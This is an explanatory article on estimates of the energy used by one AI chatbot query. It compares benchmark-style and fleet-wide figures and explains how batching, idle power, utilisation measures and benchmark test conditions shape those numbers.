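# Benchmark-style and fleet-wide estimates of the energy used by an AI query

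## What a per-query energy figure counts, and how far published figures disagree

The energy per query of an AI chatbot is the electricity that computers use to answer one prompt, usually given in watt-hours (Wh). Since 2023, researchers and companies have published dozens of figures for an ordinary text answer. The highest is about a hundred times the lowest, partly because the figures cover different things. Some cover a single chip running near its limit in a test, while others cover a fleet, which is all the machines that serve a product across all data centres, including idle ones.

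*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, by Google researchers Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), gives both a benchmark-style and a fleet-wide energy figure for the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant. The benchmark-style figure, 0.10 Wh, covers only the active AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres, under high utilisation (the share of a machine's or fleet's capacity doing useful work). The fleet-wide figure, 0.24 Wh, covers all the machines serving the product at their real utilisation.

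### Watts, chips and tokens

A watt is a rate of electricity use, and a watt-hour is the amount a one-watt device uses in an hour. A common estimate for one chatbot answer is 0.3 Wh, which a 10-watt LED bulb uses in a little under two minutes. That is too little to notice on a household bill, but it matters when multiplied by the number of queries. Epoch AI, in *How much energy does ChatGPT use* (2025), used a figure of one billion ChatGPT messages a day. At 0.3 Wh each, that is a constant draw of about 12.5 megawatts. At 3 Wh each, the older and much-quoted estimate, it would be 125 megawatts.

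The arithmetic of an AI model runs on accelerators, which are specialised chips such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Accelerators sit in a server and depend on a host, meaning the server's ordinary processor, memory and other supporting parts. According to Epoch AI's hardware numbers, Nvidia rates its H100 accelerator at 700 watts, while a standard server with eight of them can draw 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per accelerator. The building around the server raises the total to as much as 1,500 watts per accelerator. These are maximum ratings, and real consumption is lower, but counting only the accelerator can miss more than half of the power.

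Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures how much electricity the building adds. It is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. If the servers use 0.20 Wh on an answer and the PUE is 1.09, which is Google's fleet average, the whole data centre uses 0.20 × 1.09 = 0.218 Wh. In a building with a PUE of 1.6, the same answer would take 0.32 Wh. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), puts the PUE of the best large facilities at roughly 1.1 to 1.2 and that of older or company-run sites at 1.5 to 1.7.

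A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that Microsoft describes as roughly three-quarters of a word each. The model first processes the prompt (prefill), and it can work on many of the prompt's tokens at once. It then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding), with a fresh pass through the model for each token. Both phases use energy, so the energy used by a query depends on the length of both the prompt and the answer.

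The energy used by a query depends heavily on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (2026), by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, calculates a median of 0.31 Wh per query for very large models. As Mytton points out in *Energy use of AI inference*, that figure assumes a median answer length of 300 tokens. With a median of 5,000 tokens, which a model might produce when writing out a long chain of reasoning, the result rises to 3.91 Wh. For longer prompts, Epoch AI estimates about 2.5 Wh for a query that comes with a 10,000-token document and almost 40 Wh for one with 100,000 tokens. A per-query figure therefore means little unless its author specifies the type of query. The figures compared below are for short text exchanges unless otherwise stated.

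### The measurement boundary

The measurement boundary is the list of equipment whose electricity a study counts. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, an open database of 134 published estimates for various AI tasks, breaks it into five components and records which of them each estimate covers. Of the 134 estimates, 132 give an energy value, and their coverage is patchy:

- Accelerators, the chips that serve the request. 127 of the 132 estimates include them.
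- Host, the processors, memory and other server parts around the accelerators. 112 include it.
- Idle capacity, machines switched on and reserved for the service but not serving requests at that moment. Only one estimate includes all of it; another 17 include part of it or an approximation.
- Facility overhead, mainly cooling and power conversion, which analysts usually add by means of PUE. 94 include it.
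- Manufacture of the hardware, spread over its working life. No estimate of energy per task includes it.

Evidence is most limited on idle capacity, the spare machines an operator keeps running so that the service survives a surge in traffic or a failure elsewhere. These machines draw power without answering queries, and outsiders have almost no way of finding out how many there are. The only complete count is Google's, so most of what is known about idle capacity in commercial chatbot services comes from one company.

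Analysts also usually leave out the energy used by model training, the networks that carry the prompt and the answer, and the user's phone or laptop. Elsworth and colleagues exclude all three. They leave out external networks and users' devices because Google does not control them, and they estimate that the network inside the data centre uses a negligible amount of energy for a text prompt. They leave training to future work.

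Training is the exclusion that could change a per-query figure most. Epoch AI puts the training of models comparable to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model when it wrote, at 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months. GPT-4o had been in service for nine months by then. Spreading one such training run over nine months of messages, at a billion a day, adds between 0.16 and 0.20 Wh to each message, more than half of the 0.3 Wh estimate that excludes training. This counts only the final run. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a newer guide from Epoch AI, notes that developers use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models. The guide gives about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Because that figure includes more than the 0.3 Wh estimate does, the difference between them doesn't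 show that chatbots have become less efficient.

A decent argument for leaving training out of a per-query figure is that training happens once, and one more message does not cause any more of it. Someone deciding whether to send a prompt needs to know only the energy used to serve it, though an AI company's total footprint should include training and all its other energy use.

The energy used to make AI chips is harder to estimate than the energy used to run them, and probably smaller. Epoch AI's rough check uses the electricity consumption of TSMC, which makes most of the world's AI chips. TSMC used 24 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, an average of 2.7 gigawatts, which is in the same range as the power draw of the GPUs it produced that year. But the GPUs run for several years, and much of TSMC's electricity goes into making non-AI chips.

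### Where the figures come from

Bahi sorts the evidence into three kinds. The first is measurement on test hardware. A researcher runs an open model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on known machines and meters the electricity. The result is reliable for that model on that machine. It doesn't cover commercial products such as ChatGPT, whose models outsiders cannot run, and it often includes only the accelerator's electricity because that is the easiest to meter. The IEA's chart of consumption by model type shows only GPU electricity because the IEA considers that measurement the most reliable.

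The second kind is calculation from public data. An analyst estimates how much arithmetic an answer needs, looks up the speed and power use of the chips, and assumes how well the operator uses them. This method works for any product, even one whose details are secret, but the result depends on the assumptions. Epoch AI's central estimate is 0.3 Wh, but it says other assumptions about model size, utilisation and answer length would lower it to about 0.1 Wh or raise it to between 1 and 4 Wh. Calculations account for 98 of TokWatt's 134 estimates, and 91 of the 134 come from one modelling study.

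Only operators can directly measure the energy their own systems use, and they have published only a handful of disclosures. Google published a figure along with its method. That figure is also a measurement, taken on working machines rather than test hardware, though outsiders cannot repeat it. OpenAI published a figure without a method, and the French developer Mistral AI published emissions and water use for its Large 2 model but no energy per answer.

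### The published figures

For two years the standard figure was 3 Wh per query. It comes from de Vries (2023), *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the journal *Joule* that reached it in two ways. One started from a remark by the chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. De Vries multiplied Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search by ten. This method treats a cost ratio as an energy ratio and relies on a search figure that was 14 years old.

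De Vries's second method is better. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that ChatGPT ran on 3,617 servers and answered 195 million requests a day. Running around the clock at 6.5 kilowatts each, those servers would use 564 megawatt-hours a day, or 2.9 Wh per request. De Vries rightly wrote "at most", since the calculation assumes that every server draws full power all day. He also had a measurement that seemed to agree. The company Hugging Face had metered its BLOOM model at 3.96 Wh per request, but in a research deployment that handled requests one at a time, which commercial services do not do.

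Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 0.3 Wh is a tenth of the earlier figure of 3 Wh. Epoch AI attributes the difference mainly to the length of the answer. SemiAnalysis assumed 2,000 tokens of output per query, while Epoch AI assumed 500, which it also considered high. The rest of the difference comes from a newer chip, a somewhat smaller model and servers running below full power. The drop therefore reflects the correction of an unrealistic assumption as well as technical progress.

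OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post on 10 June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, or what an oven uses in a little over a second (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not say which equipment this covers or what counts as a query, and Elsworth and colleagues object that this makes the figure impossible to compare with other estimates. It is close to Epoch AI's estimate, which is mildly reassuring about both, but it cannot confirm that estimate very precisely without those details.

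| Source | Wh per query | What the figure describes | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries (2023) | about 3 | ChatGPT in early 2023; now of historical interest | Calculation |
| Epoch AI (2025) | 0.3 | GPT-4o, 500-token answer | Calculation |
| Altman, quoted by Willison (2025) | 0.34 | Average ChatGPT query, boundary unknown | Operator's statement, no method |
| Elsworth and colleagues (2025) | 0.24 | Median Gemini text prompt: accelerators, host, idle capacity and facility overhead | Operator's measurement |
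| Elsworth and colleagues (2025) | 0.10 | Median Gemini text prompt: active accelerators only, most efficient data centres | Operator's measurement |
| Oviedo and colleagues (2026) | 0.31 | Very large models in large-scale service, median | Calculation |

The Microsoft team's central estimate is 0.31 Wh, but the middle half of its results runs from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. The Microsoft figure is sometimes given as 0.34 Wh, which is the value the IEA quotes from the preprint, *Energy Use of AI Inference* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025). This value is unrelated to Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh.

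The IEA's 2026 report adds no newer figure from an operator. It repeats Google's 0.24 Wh and OpenAI's 0.34 Wh but says both are probably now too high, since Google reported a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt over the 12 months to May 2025. For its own calculation, the IEA assumes an average of 1 Wh per query, set deliberately high to allow for heavier work such as reasoning and image generation. Ten billion such queries a day would use about 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of what data centres consume. The 1 Wh figure is a round number chosen to illustrate scale, not a measurement.

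TokWatt gives the widest view of the disagreement, with 33 estimates for a short chat answer. After Bahi adjusts them to a common boundary, they range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh. The lowest is for a small open model with eight billion parameters, and the highest is de Vries's 2.9 Wh with facility overhead added. These two figures estimate different things, and much of the hundredfold spread similarly comes from comparing large models with small ones and 2023 with 2025.

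The range narrows when Bahi compares similar systems. Five of the 33 figures describe either the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a typical large model in commercial service. They lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, so the highest is 1.8 times the lowest. One is Google's fleet measurement, one is Altman's statement, and three are calculations by different groups. The five agree better than the public argument suggests, but this agreement deserves some caution because Altman's boundary is unknown and Google's figure includes all its idle capacity, which Bahi's common boundary leaves out. The result also depends on which systems count as comparable. Adding modelled figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning raises the ratio of highest to lowest from 1.8 to 4.

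Energy estimates can differ widely even for the same model. Elsworth and colleagues compare two sets of measurements of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. One gives about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour (1.7 Wh per prompt) and the other about 3,600 (0.28 Wh per prompt), a sixfold difference that model size cannot explain.

Google's two figures, 0.24 Wh and 0.10 Wh per prompt, describe the same product in the same month, so neither the product nor the date explains the gap. Counting only the accelerators lowers the figure from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh. Looking only at the data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, which Elsworth and colleagues use as a stand-in for busier machines, lowers it further to 0.10 Wh. Other published figures may also disagree because of what people count and how busy the machines are, but this comparison doesn't show how much each factor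 contributes.

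## Why a busier accelerator uses less energy per query

Busier machines should use less energy per query for two physical reasons. First, an accelerator can batch requests, generating text for many of them in a single pass through the model with little more electricity than one request would need. Second, a machine draws some electricity, called idle power, whether or not it has work, and each query's share of that power is smaller when traffic is heavy.

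Batching saves energy according to how many requests reach the same accelerator at the same moment, while the saving from spreading idle power over more queries depends on how much work the machine does over all the hours it stays on. The two savings often go together, but an operator can lose one and keep the other, so a single percentage for "utilisation" is rarely enough to work out how much energy a query used.

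### One read of the weights for many requests

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training. To generate a token, the accelerator has to move all of them from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. (It moves fewer for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.) Every request uses the same weights, so when the accelerator serves 64 requests together, reading the weights once yields 64 tokens, one for each request, instead of the single token it would yield with only one request.

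In an idealised example, a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each has 16 GB of weights and runs on an Nvidia H100, whose memory delivers 3,350 GB a second. Reading the weights once takes 16 ÷ 3,350 seconds, or about 4.8 milliseconds. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same calculation to set an upper limit on the speed of a single request, which here is about 209 tokens a second.

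A joule is one watt for one second, so 1 Wh is 3,600 joules. If the H100 draws its rated 700 watts throughout, each step uses 700 watts × 0.0048 seconds, or about 3.3 joules, whatever the batch size (the number of requests the accelerator processes together).

- At a batch size of 1, a token costs 3.3 joules, and a 300-token answer costs about 0.28 Wh.
- At a batch size of 64, a token costs 0.052 joules, and the same answer costs about 0.004 Wh.

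The example leaves out the extra arithmetic for the other 63 requests, which makes little difference at this batch size. An H100 can do about 990 trillion calculations a second at this precision. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), generating text for one request uses only about 1/295 of that capacity, because the circuits spend nearly all their time waiting for memory. The arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights only when the batch reaches about 295 requests. At a batch size of 64, it takes roughly one millisecond and can be done during the 4.8 milliseconds spent reading the weights.

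### What the idealised example leaves out

The 64-fold saving is an upper limit, mainly because it leaves out the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text in a conversation so far. Each request has its own cache, and the accelerator reads it at every step. A larger batch spreads each read of the weights over more tokens, but every added request also adds another cache to read.

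The cache is large enough to matter even in ordinary chats. Each token takes up about 131 kilobytes in Llama 3.1 8B, based on the layer sizes listed in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026). A 2,048-token conversation therefore has a 0.27 GB cache, and 64 such conversations need 17 GB, slightly more than the weights. This makes the step take about twice as long and reduces the saving from batching from 64-fold to about 31-fold. For very long conversations with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, *HiKV* (2026) puts the cache's share of memory traffic at around 20% with one request and over 90% with 64.

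The example also assumes that the memory runs at full speed. Chen timed single-request generation on four types of GPU. On the H100, a step of Llama 3.1 8B with 2,048 tokens of context took about 16 milliseconds, more than three times the ideal reading time. Part of the delay came from the server's ordinary processor, which launches many small operations in turn. With a similar model, launching the whole series of operations at once made the H100 about 1.26 times faster. Chen's tests did not use production serving software, so a commercial service may lose less time. The processor launches the operations once per step, not once per request, so batching also spreads the launch time across requests.

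A larger batch also raises the accelerator's power draw because more of the chip's circuits are active, and this offsets some of the energy saved per query.

Finally, the example covers only the generation of the answer. During prefill, the accelerator already handles many of the prompt's tokens at once, so adding more requests saves less energy per token. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the energy of a batch as a fixed part, which includes prefill, plus an amount for each step of generation. With ten-token answers, raising the batch size from 1 to 16 cut energy per token 6.31-fold for a 512-token prompt, but only 1.17-fold for a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. A service that mostly processes long documents and produces short replies therefore gains much less from batching than a chatbot does.

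Vellaisamy and colleagues' data also show why energy per token is a poor substitute for energy per query. In a batch of 16 requests to a small Llama model, lengthening the answers from 10 to 512 tokens cut energy per token from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, because the fixed part of the energy was spread over more tokens. But the energy for the whole batch rose from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules, so each query used five times as much.

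### How much larger batches save in practice

The largest set of measurements comes from *Where Do the Joules Go?* by Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), a University of Michigan study of 46 models on seven kinds of task, including chat, reasoning, coding, and image and video generation. They tested 1,858 configurations on the H100 and its successor, the B200, varying the batch size and number of GPUs for each model. They ran the language models on vLLM, a widely used serving program that fills each freed place in the batch with a waiting request.

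For language models, Chung and colleagues measured the energy the GPUs used while the batch stayed full and divided it by the number of tokens generated. This method isolates the effect of batch size well, but it leaves out the energy used by the host, by cooling and during any time without traffic. The results are benchmark-style figures, and the gains they show are in addition to any energy a service saves by keeping its machines busy for more of the day.

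Larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. Energy per token falls steeply at first, then levels off as the chip approaches its limits. Qwen 3 Coder, a model for programming, was close to its limit at a batch size of about 512. DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, was still becoming more efficient at the largest batch that fitted in memory.

Other studies give quite different factors, mostly because they start from different batch sizes:

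- *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (2026), which goes from a batch of 1 to a batch of 64, reports a fall of more than tenfold.
- Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TokenPowerBench*, started at 32 and went up to 1,024. They found a two- to threefold difference, with the steepest fall between 32 and 256.
- *Benchmarking Energy Efficiency of Large Language Models Using vLLM* (2025) reports that energy per request stops falling at about 100 simultaneous requests. For one model with 6.9 billion parameters it levelled off at about 40.

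These results are fairly consistent. Most of the saving comes from batching the first few dozen requests, so the measured effect is much larger in a study that includes a batch size of 1 than in one that starts at 32. For a commercial chatbot, the relevant comparison is between moderate and large batches, where a factor of two to five seems more realistic than 64.

Batch size can also change which of two ways of running a model uses less energy. Chung and colleagues compared 16-bit weights with 8-bit weights, which take half the memory and should use less energy. At batch sizes of 8 to 16, the 8-bit versions used more energy in all seven comparisons, by 13% to 56%. At batch sizes of 65 to 256, they used less in 11 of 12. Someone who tested only small batches would therefore have recommended the format that usually uses more energy on a busy service.

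### Chat answers and reasoning answers from the same model

Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, can answer directly or reason at length first, so Chung and colleagues could compare its short and long answers on one B200.

| | Chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| Largest batch size | 512 | 128 |
| Energy per token at a batch size of 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J |
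| Energy per token at the largest batch size | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per answer at the largest batch size | 95 J (0.026 Wh) | 2,192 J (0.61 Wh) |

Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 requests reduces the energy per token of a chat answer by 28%. This is far less than a factor of three to five, but 128 is already a large batch.

A reasoning answer uses 23 times as much energy as a chat answer, mainly because it is 11.2 times as long. Each token also uses 1.5 times as much energy at the same batch size, because the accelerator has a longer cache to read. The reasoning task can't fill the chip as well, and its smaller batch adds a further factor of 1.4. These three factors, taken from the table, multiply to about 23, and the effect of utilisation is the smallest of them in this comparison.

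### Why operators cannot keep enlarging the batch

Larger batches save energy, but operators can't increase the batch size indefinitely because users will wait only so long for a response and the accelerator has limited memory.

A larger batch makes each user wait longer for the next token. *GPU-to-Grid* (Liang, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives throughput as batch size divided by the time between tokens. Suppose a batch of 64 produces a token for each user every 20 milliseconds, and a batch of 256 does so every 50 milliseconds. The larger batch raises total output from 3,200 to 5,120 tokens a second, but each user's text appears at 20 tokens a second instead of 50. The slowest speed the operator will accept therefore limits the batch size.

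There is little reason to use very small batches, though. Liang and colleagues set a minimum batch size of 8 because smaller batches greatly reduced throughput without making the text appear any faster. This matches the idealised example, in which reading the weights takes the same time for one request as for eight.

A tight limit on the delay between tokens can make older hardware more efficient. When Chung and colleagues allowed at most 50 milliseconds between tokens, one Qwen 3 reasoning model used 53% less energy on two older H100s than on one newer B200. The H100s shared the work and could handle a batch of 128 within the limit, compared with 64 on the B200. With looser limits, the B200 usually used less energy.

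Memory is the other constraint, and long answers use it up. According to Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Qwen 3 32B needs 256 kilobytes of cache per token. By the end of an average chat answer, the cache for that answer takes up about 0.16 GB. By the end of an average reasoning answer, it takes up about 1.8 GB. The model's weights occupy about 64 GB of the B200's 180 GB, which leaves room for around 60 finished reasoning answers or 700 finished chat answers. (The real limit for reasoning is higher than 60 because most of the answers in a batch are only partly written.)

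Adding memory can therefore save energy even when it means adding chips. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B nearly fills the memory of a single H100, which limits the batch size to 64. With two H100s, Chung and colleagues could raise the batch size to 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68%. A single B200 already had enough memory, so adding a second only added overhead.

### Idle power and the load formula

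An accelerator also draws power when it has no queries to process. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, measured an H100 at 71.8 watts with nothing running and at 121.7 watts, or 17% of its rated power, once an idle program had opened a connection to the chip. The amount of data in memory made no measurable difference. The extra power comes from the chip's clock, which jumps from 345 to 1,980 megahertz as soon as a program connects and stays there.

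The clock doesn't slow down again even if the wait is long. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) kept a loaded GPU waiting for up to 2,048 seconds, and its power stayed high throughout. They also monitored 756 GPUs in a university cluster for 31 days. GPUs serving live requests were almost idle for 61% of their loaded time, which accounted for 48% of their energy. A university cluster is probably quieter than a commercial chatbot, so they also replayed five traffic records from OpenAI, Qwen and Microsoft's Azure services on their own machines. The idle share of energy ranged from 7% to 65%. They ran only one model on one type of GPU, so these figures show that the problem exists in commercial traffic patterns but don't establish how large it is for any particular company.

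A simple formula shows what idle power does to energy per query. Let P_idle be the power of a server with no traffic, P_max its power at full load, and u its load, meaning the queries it serves as a share of the most it could serve. Assume that power rises in a straight line between the two:

power at load u = P_idle + u × (P_max − P_idle)

The number of queries served in an hour is proportional to u, so dividing the power by u gives the energy per query. Dividing that by P_max, the corresponding value at full load, gives the energy per query relative to a fully loaded server:

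relative energy per query = (P_idle/u + P_max − P_idle) / P_max

Oviedo and colleagues assume that a server with eight H100s draws 2.7 kilowatts when idle and 11.3 kilowatts at peak. At half load, the formula gives (5.4 + 8.6) / 11.3 = 1.24, so each query uses 24% more energy than at full load.

| Load | Energy per query relative to full load |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 1.08 |
| 50% | 1.24 |
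| 20% | 1.96 |
| 10% | 3.15 |

As the load falls, the energy per query rises slowly over most of the range and then quickly. With these numbers, it doesn't double until the load drops below about a fifth. If the formula is right, moderate differences in load between two well-run services can't explain large differences in their energy per query. How low a real service's load falls depends on how much demand varies over the day and how many machines the service keeps in reserve.

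### When the straight line fails

The formula assumes that a server at 10% load does a tenth of the work and uses a tenth of the extra power. This is reasonable if the server runs full batches a tenth of the time and is idle otherwise, but wrong if a slow, steady stream of requests keeps it running small batches continuously. With small batches, the accelerator still reads all the weights at every step but produces far fewer tokens per read.

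In the idealised model from earlier, suppose eight H100s can each handle 64 requests at once, but there are only 64 requests to share among them. Each H100 draws 700 watts when working and 122 watts when idle.

If all 64 requests go to one accelerator, it draws 700 watts and the other seven draw 122 watts each, for a total of about 1,550 watts. Energy per token is then 2.2 times that of a fully loaded system, which matches the load formula for a load of one eighth. If the operator instead sends eight requests to each accelerator, all eight work continuously and draw 5,600 watts in total. The output is the same, but the energy per token is eight times that of a fully loaded system. The real figure would be lower, because an accelerator with a small batch draws somewhat less than 700 watts. Even so, how an operator distributes light traffic can affect energy per token more than the load itself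 does.

*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports the same effect in measurements of a server with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. As traffic rose from 1 to 16 requests a second, output increased from 401 to 1,494 tokens a second, while the power of the whole system rose only from 1,185 to 1,375 watts. Energy per token therefore fell from 2.96 to 0.92 joules, a factor of 3.2.

The lightest traffic in that test was 27% of the highest output. With Microsoft's ratio of idle to peak power, the load formula predicts that each token would take 1.65 times as much energy at this load as at the highest output, but the measured figure was nearly twice that. Different hardware may explain some of the gap, but the main reason is probably that power jumps as soon as the server has any work and then barely rises. A straight line through the power readings at the lightest and heaviest loads gives about 1,115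 watts at zero traffic, or 81% of the maximum. For a server that always has a few requests in progress, this is a better basis for estimating its energy use than its true idle power. Some of this fixed power goes to the ordinary processors rather than the GPUs. They drew about 340 watts at every level of traffic.

The load formula is therefore best treated as a lower estimate of how much light traffic raises the energy per query. It works for an operator who packs requests onto a few machines and leaves the rest idle, but it can be too low by a factor of two or more for an operator who spreads requests evenly.

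### Six meanings of "utilisation"

Published work uses "utilisation" for at least six measures. These measures give widely different values for an H100 running an 8-billion-parameter model for one request at a time, with the next request always waiting.

| Measure | What it compares | H100 serving one request at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Time busy | Time with any operation running on the chip, out of total time | High, close to 100% if there are few gaps between operations |
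| Arithmetic capacity used | Calculations done, out of the most the chip could do | Below 1% |
| Share of rated power | Power drawn, out of the rated maximum | Above the idle level of 17%, but lower than with a large batch |
| Batch occupancy | Requests in the batch, out of the most allowed | 1.6% if the limit is 64 |
| Share of reserved time active | Time spent working, out of the time the service holds the chip | 100%, since a request is always waiting |
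| Share of fleet capacity used | Queries served, out of the most that all machines could serve | Unknown from one chip; at most about 2% if every chip ran this way |

The same chip looks fully used by two of these measures and almost unused by three others. Only a measure based on output, such as the share of capacity used, should be used as u in the load formula. Using the share of time the chip is busy would wrongly suggest that it was at full load and that no energy could be saved. In the idealised case, a full batch would cut its energy per token by a factor of 64.

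Time busy causes the most confusion because it is the easiest measure to obtain. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, shows it as "GPU utilization". *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) defines this as the percentage of time that at least one operation is active on the GPU, however little of the chip that operation uses. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) warns that a high value may simply mean the chip is waiting for memory.

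More detailed tools can also mislead. Siavashi and colleagues used Nvidia's profiler to examine an H100 while Qwen 3 14B generated text for 32 requests. The H100 does the main calculations in blocks of 64 rows, so the requests filled only half of each block and the chip did the rest of the arithmetic on empty rows. The profiler's "SM utilization" counter still showed about 72% for these calculations, which would suggest a chip near its limit. With one to eight requests, between 1.6% and 12.5% of each block held real data.

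Power is a better indicator of activity, though not of spare capacity. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) shows that GPU power closely tracks the number of active requests and reaches 80–90% of the rated maximum while the model processes prompts. Oviedo and colleagues assume that a heavily used server draws about 70% of its maximum power on average. A server drawing 70% of its rated power may therefore have no room for more traffic.

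Utilisation averaged over many machines is an even poorer guide to energy use. Lei and colleagues replayed traffic from an Azure coding service on eight GPUs, first spreading the requests evenly and then concentrating them on fewer GPUs while slowing the clocks of the others. Average utilisation, here the activity of the chips' computing units, hardly changed because the total work was the same, but energy use fell to 56% of its original level. However, the slowest 5% of requests took at least 80% longer with four GPUs carrying the load, and at least 93% longer with two.

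## What benchmarks and calculated estimates assume about utilisation

Larger batches use less energy per query, so a per-query figure depends on the load tested or assumed. The two best-known public benchmarks use opposite loads. AI Energy Score sends the hardware one request at a time, while ML.ENERGY keeps the batch as full as its settings allow. Analysts who calculate a figure instead of measuring it also have to assume a load, usually as a utilisation percentage, but that percentage means different things in different calculations.

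### Two opposite test conditions

AI Energy Score rates AI models from one to five stars for energy efficiency, so that developers and buyers can compare them. For each kind of task, the testers run a model on 1,000 prompts, repeat the run ten times and average the electricity the GPUs used. The official tests all use H100s, and the text-generation test uses 16-bit weights. The batch size is always 1. The test software also records the electricity used by the CPU and memory, but the score leaves this out so that differences between servers don't affect the ranking.

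ML.ENERGY comes from the University of Michigan group behind *Where Do the Joules Go?*, and its aim is to measure what a busy service would use and find ways to reduce it. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, describe the procedure for language models:

1. The testers send all the prompts to the server at once, which creates a queue.
2. The serving program, vLLM, fills the batch up to a maximum that the testers have set.
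3. The testers count energy and tokens only while the batch is full. They discard the start and end of the run, when the server handles fewer requests and uses more energy on each.
4. They divide the energy by the tokens and multiply the result by the average answer length.

energy per request = (GPU energy while the batch is full ÷ tokens generated in that time) × average tokens per answer

If the GPUs in a benchmark use 40,000 joules while generating 100,000 tokens, each token takes 0.4 joules, and a 360-token answer uses 144 joules, or 0.04 Wh. The benchmark runs under a saturated load, meaning there are always enough simultaneous requests to keep the GPUs near their highest throughput.

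Chung and colleagues tested several maximum batch sizes to find the one that used the least energy while still responding fast enough. For a chatbot running Llama 3.1 8B, they allowed an average of up to 100 milliseconds between tokens, which is fast enough for most readers. The lowest-energy setting within that limit used 44% less energy per answer than the fastest setting.

| | AI Energy Score | ML.ENERGY |
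|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Comparing models | Measuring and reducing the energy use of a busy service |
| Batch size | 1 | Full, at a maximum the testers choose |
| Equipment counted | GPUs | GPUs |
| Reported unit | Wh per 1,000 queries | Joules per answer |

Neither score includes the host, idle capacity or cooling. The two benchmarks therefore have the same measurement boundary and differ in load.

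The BLOOM measurement of about 4 Wh per request came from 18 days of operation on Nvidia's A100, the GPU generation before the H100, and included the energy used by the CPU and memory. According to Epoch AI, the system received 558 requests an hour, or about one every six and a half seconds, and its GPUs drew only about 25% of their rated power on average. Energy per request was still high because so few requests shared that power. At 4 Wh each, 558 requests an hour correspond to an average draw of about 2.2 kilowatts.

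The other study, by Samsi and colleagues in 2023, tested Meta's original LLaMA models on a heavily used system and counted only the GPUs' energy. According to Elsworth and colleagues' summary, the 65-billion-parameter version used about 0.3 Wh per response, a thirteenth of the BLOOM figure. The difference in load is not the only reason for that gap, because BLOOM also has 2.7 times as many parameters and its figure covers more equipment.

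### Llama 3.1 70B in both benchmarks

Elsworth and colleagues found a sixfold gap between two figures for Llama 3.1 70B, which looks like a direct measurement of the energy saved by batching. The higher figure, 1.72 Wh, matches AI Energy Score. The lower one, 0.28 Wh, is presumably from ML.ENERGY, since the other two measurement studies they discuss tested older models.

ML.ENERGY's own figure has since fallen much further. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026) announced version 3.0 in February, with newer software and the addition of Nvidia's B200. Oviedo and colleagues quote this version's median for Llama 3.1 70B as 0.04 Wh, a seventh of the earlier 0.28 Wh. The two ML.ENERGY figures for this model therefore differ by more than the two benchmarks originally did. Some of the drop may be due to accounting. Elsworth and colleagues mention that *MIT Technology Review* doubled ML.ENERGY's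 results to allow for cooling and other equipment, and the 0.28 Wh may include a similar allowance.

Comparing 1.72 Wh with 0.04 Wh gives a ratio of 43. Several things other than batch size could have contributed to it:

- Hardware explains little. AI Energy Score uses H100s, and the version 3.0 result comes from four H100s. (The older 0.28 Wh could come from A100s, which ML.ENERGY also used at the time.)
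- Precision explains nothing, because both tests used 16-bit weights. Oviedo and colleagues divide the 1.72 Wh by 1.7 to estimate an 8-bit equivalent of 1.01 Wh but leave the 0.04 Wh as it is, on the assumption that four H100s at 16 bits are equivalent to eight at 8 bits. Their adjustment lowers the ratio to 25.
- The models are nearly the same. The December 2025 leaderboard of AI Energy Score lists 1,719.66 Wh per 1,000 queries for Llama 3 70B and has no entry for Llama 3.1 70B. The two versions are the same size, so this probably matters little.
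- Answer length makes the gap harder to explain. The ML.ENERGY answers averaged 361 tokens, while AI Energy Score's answers seem to be far shorter.

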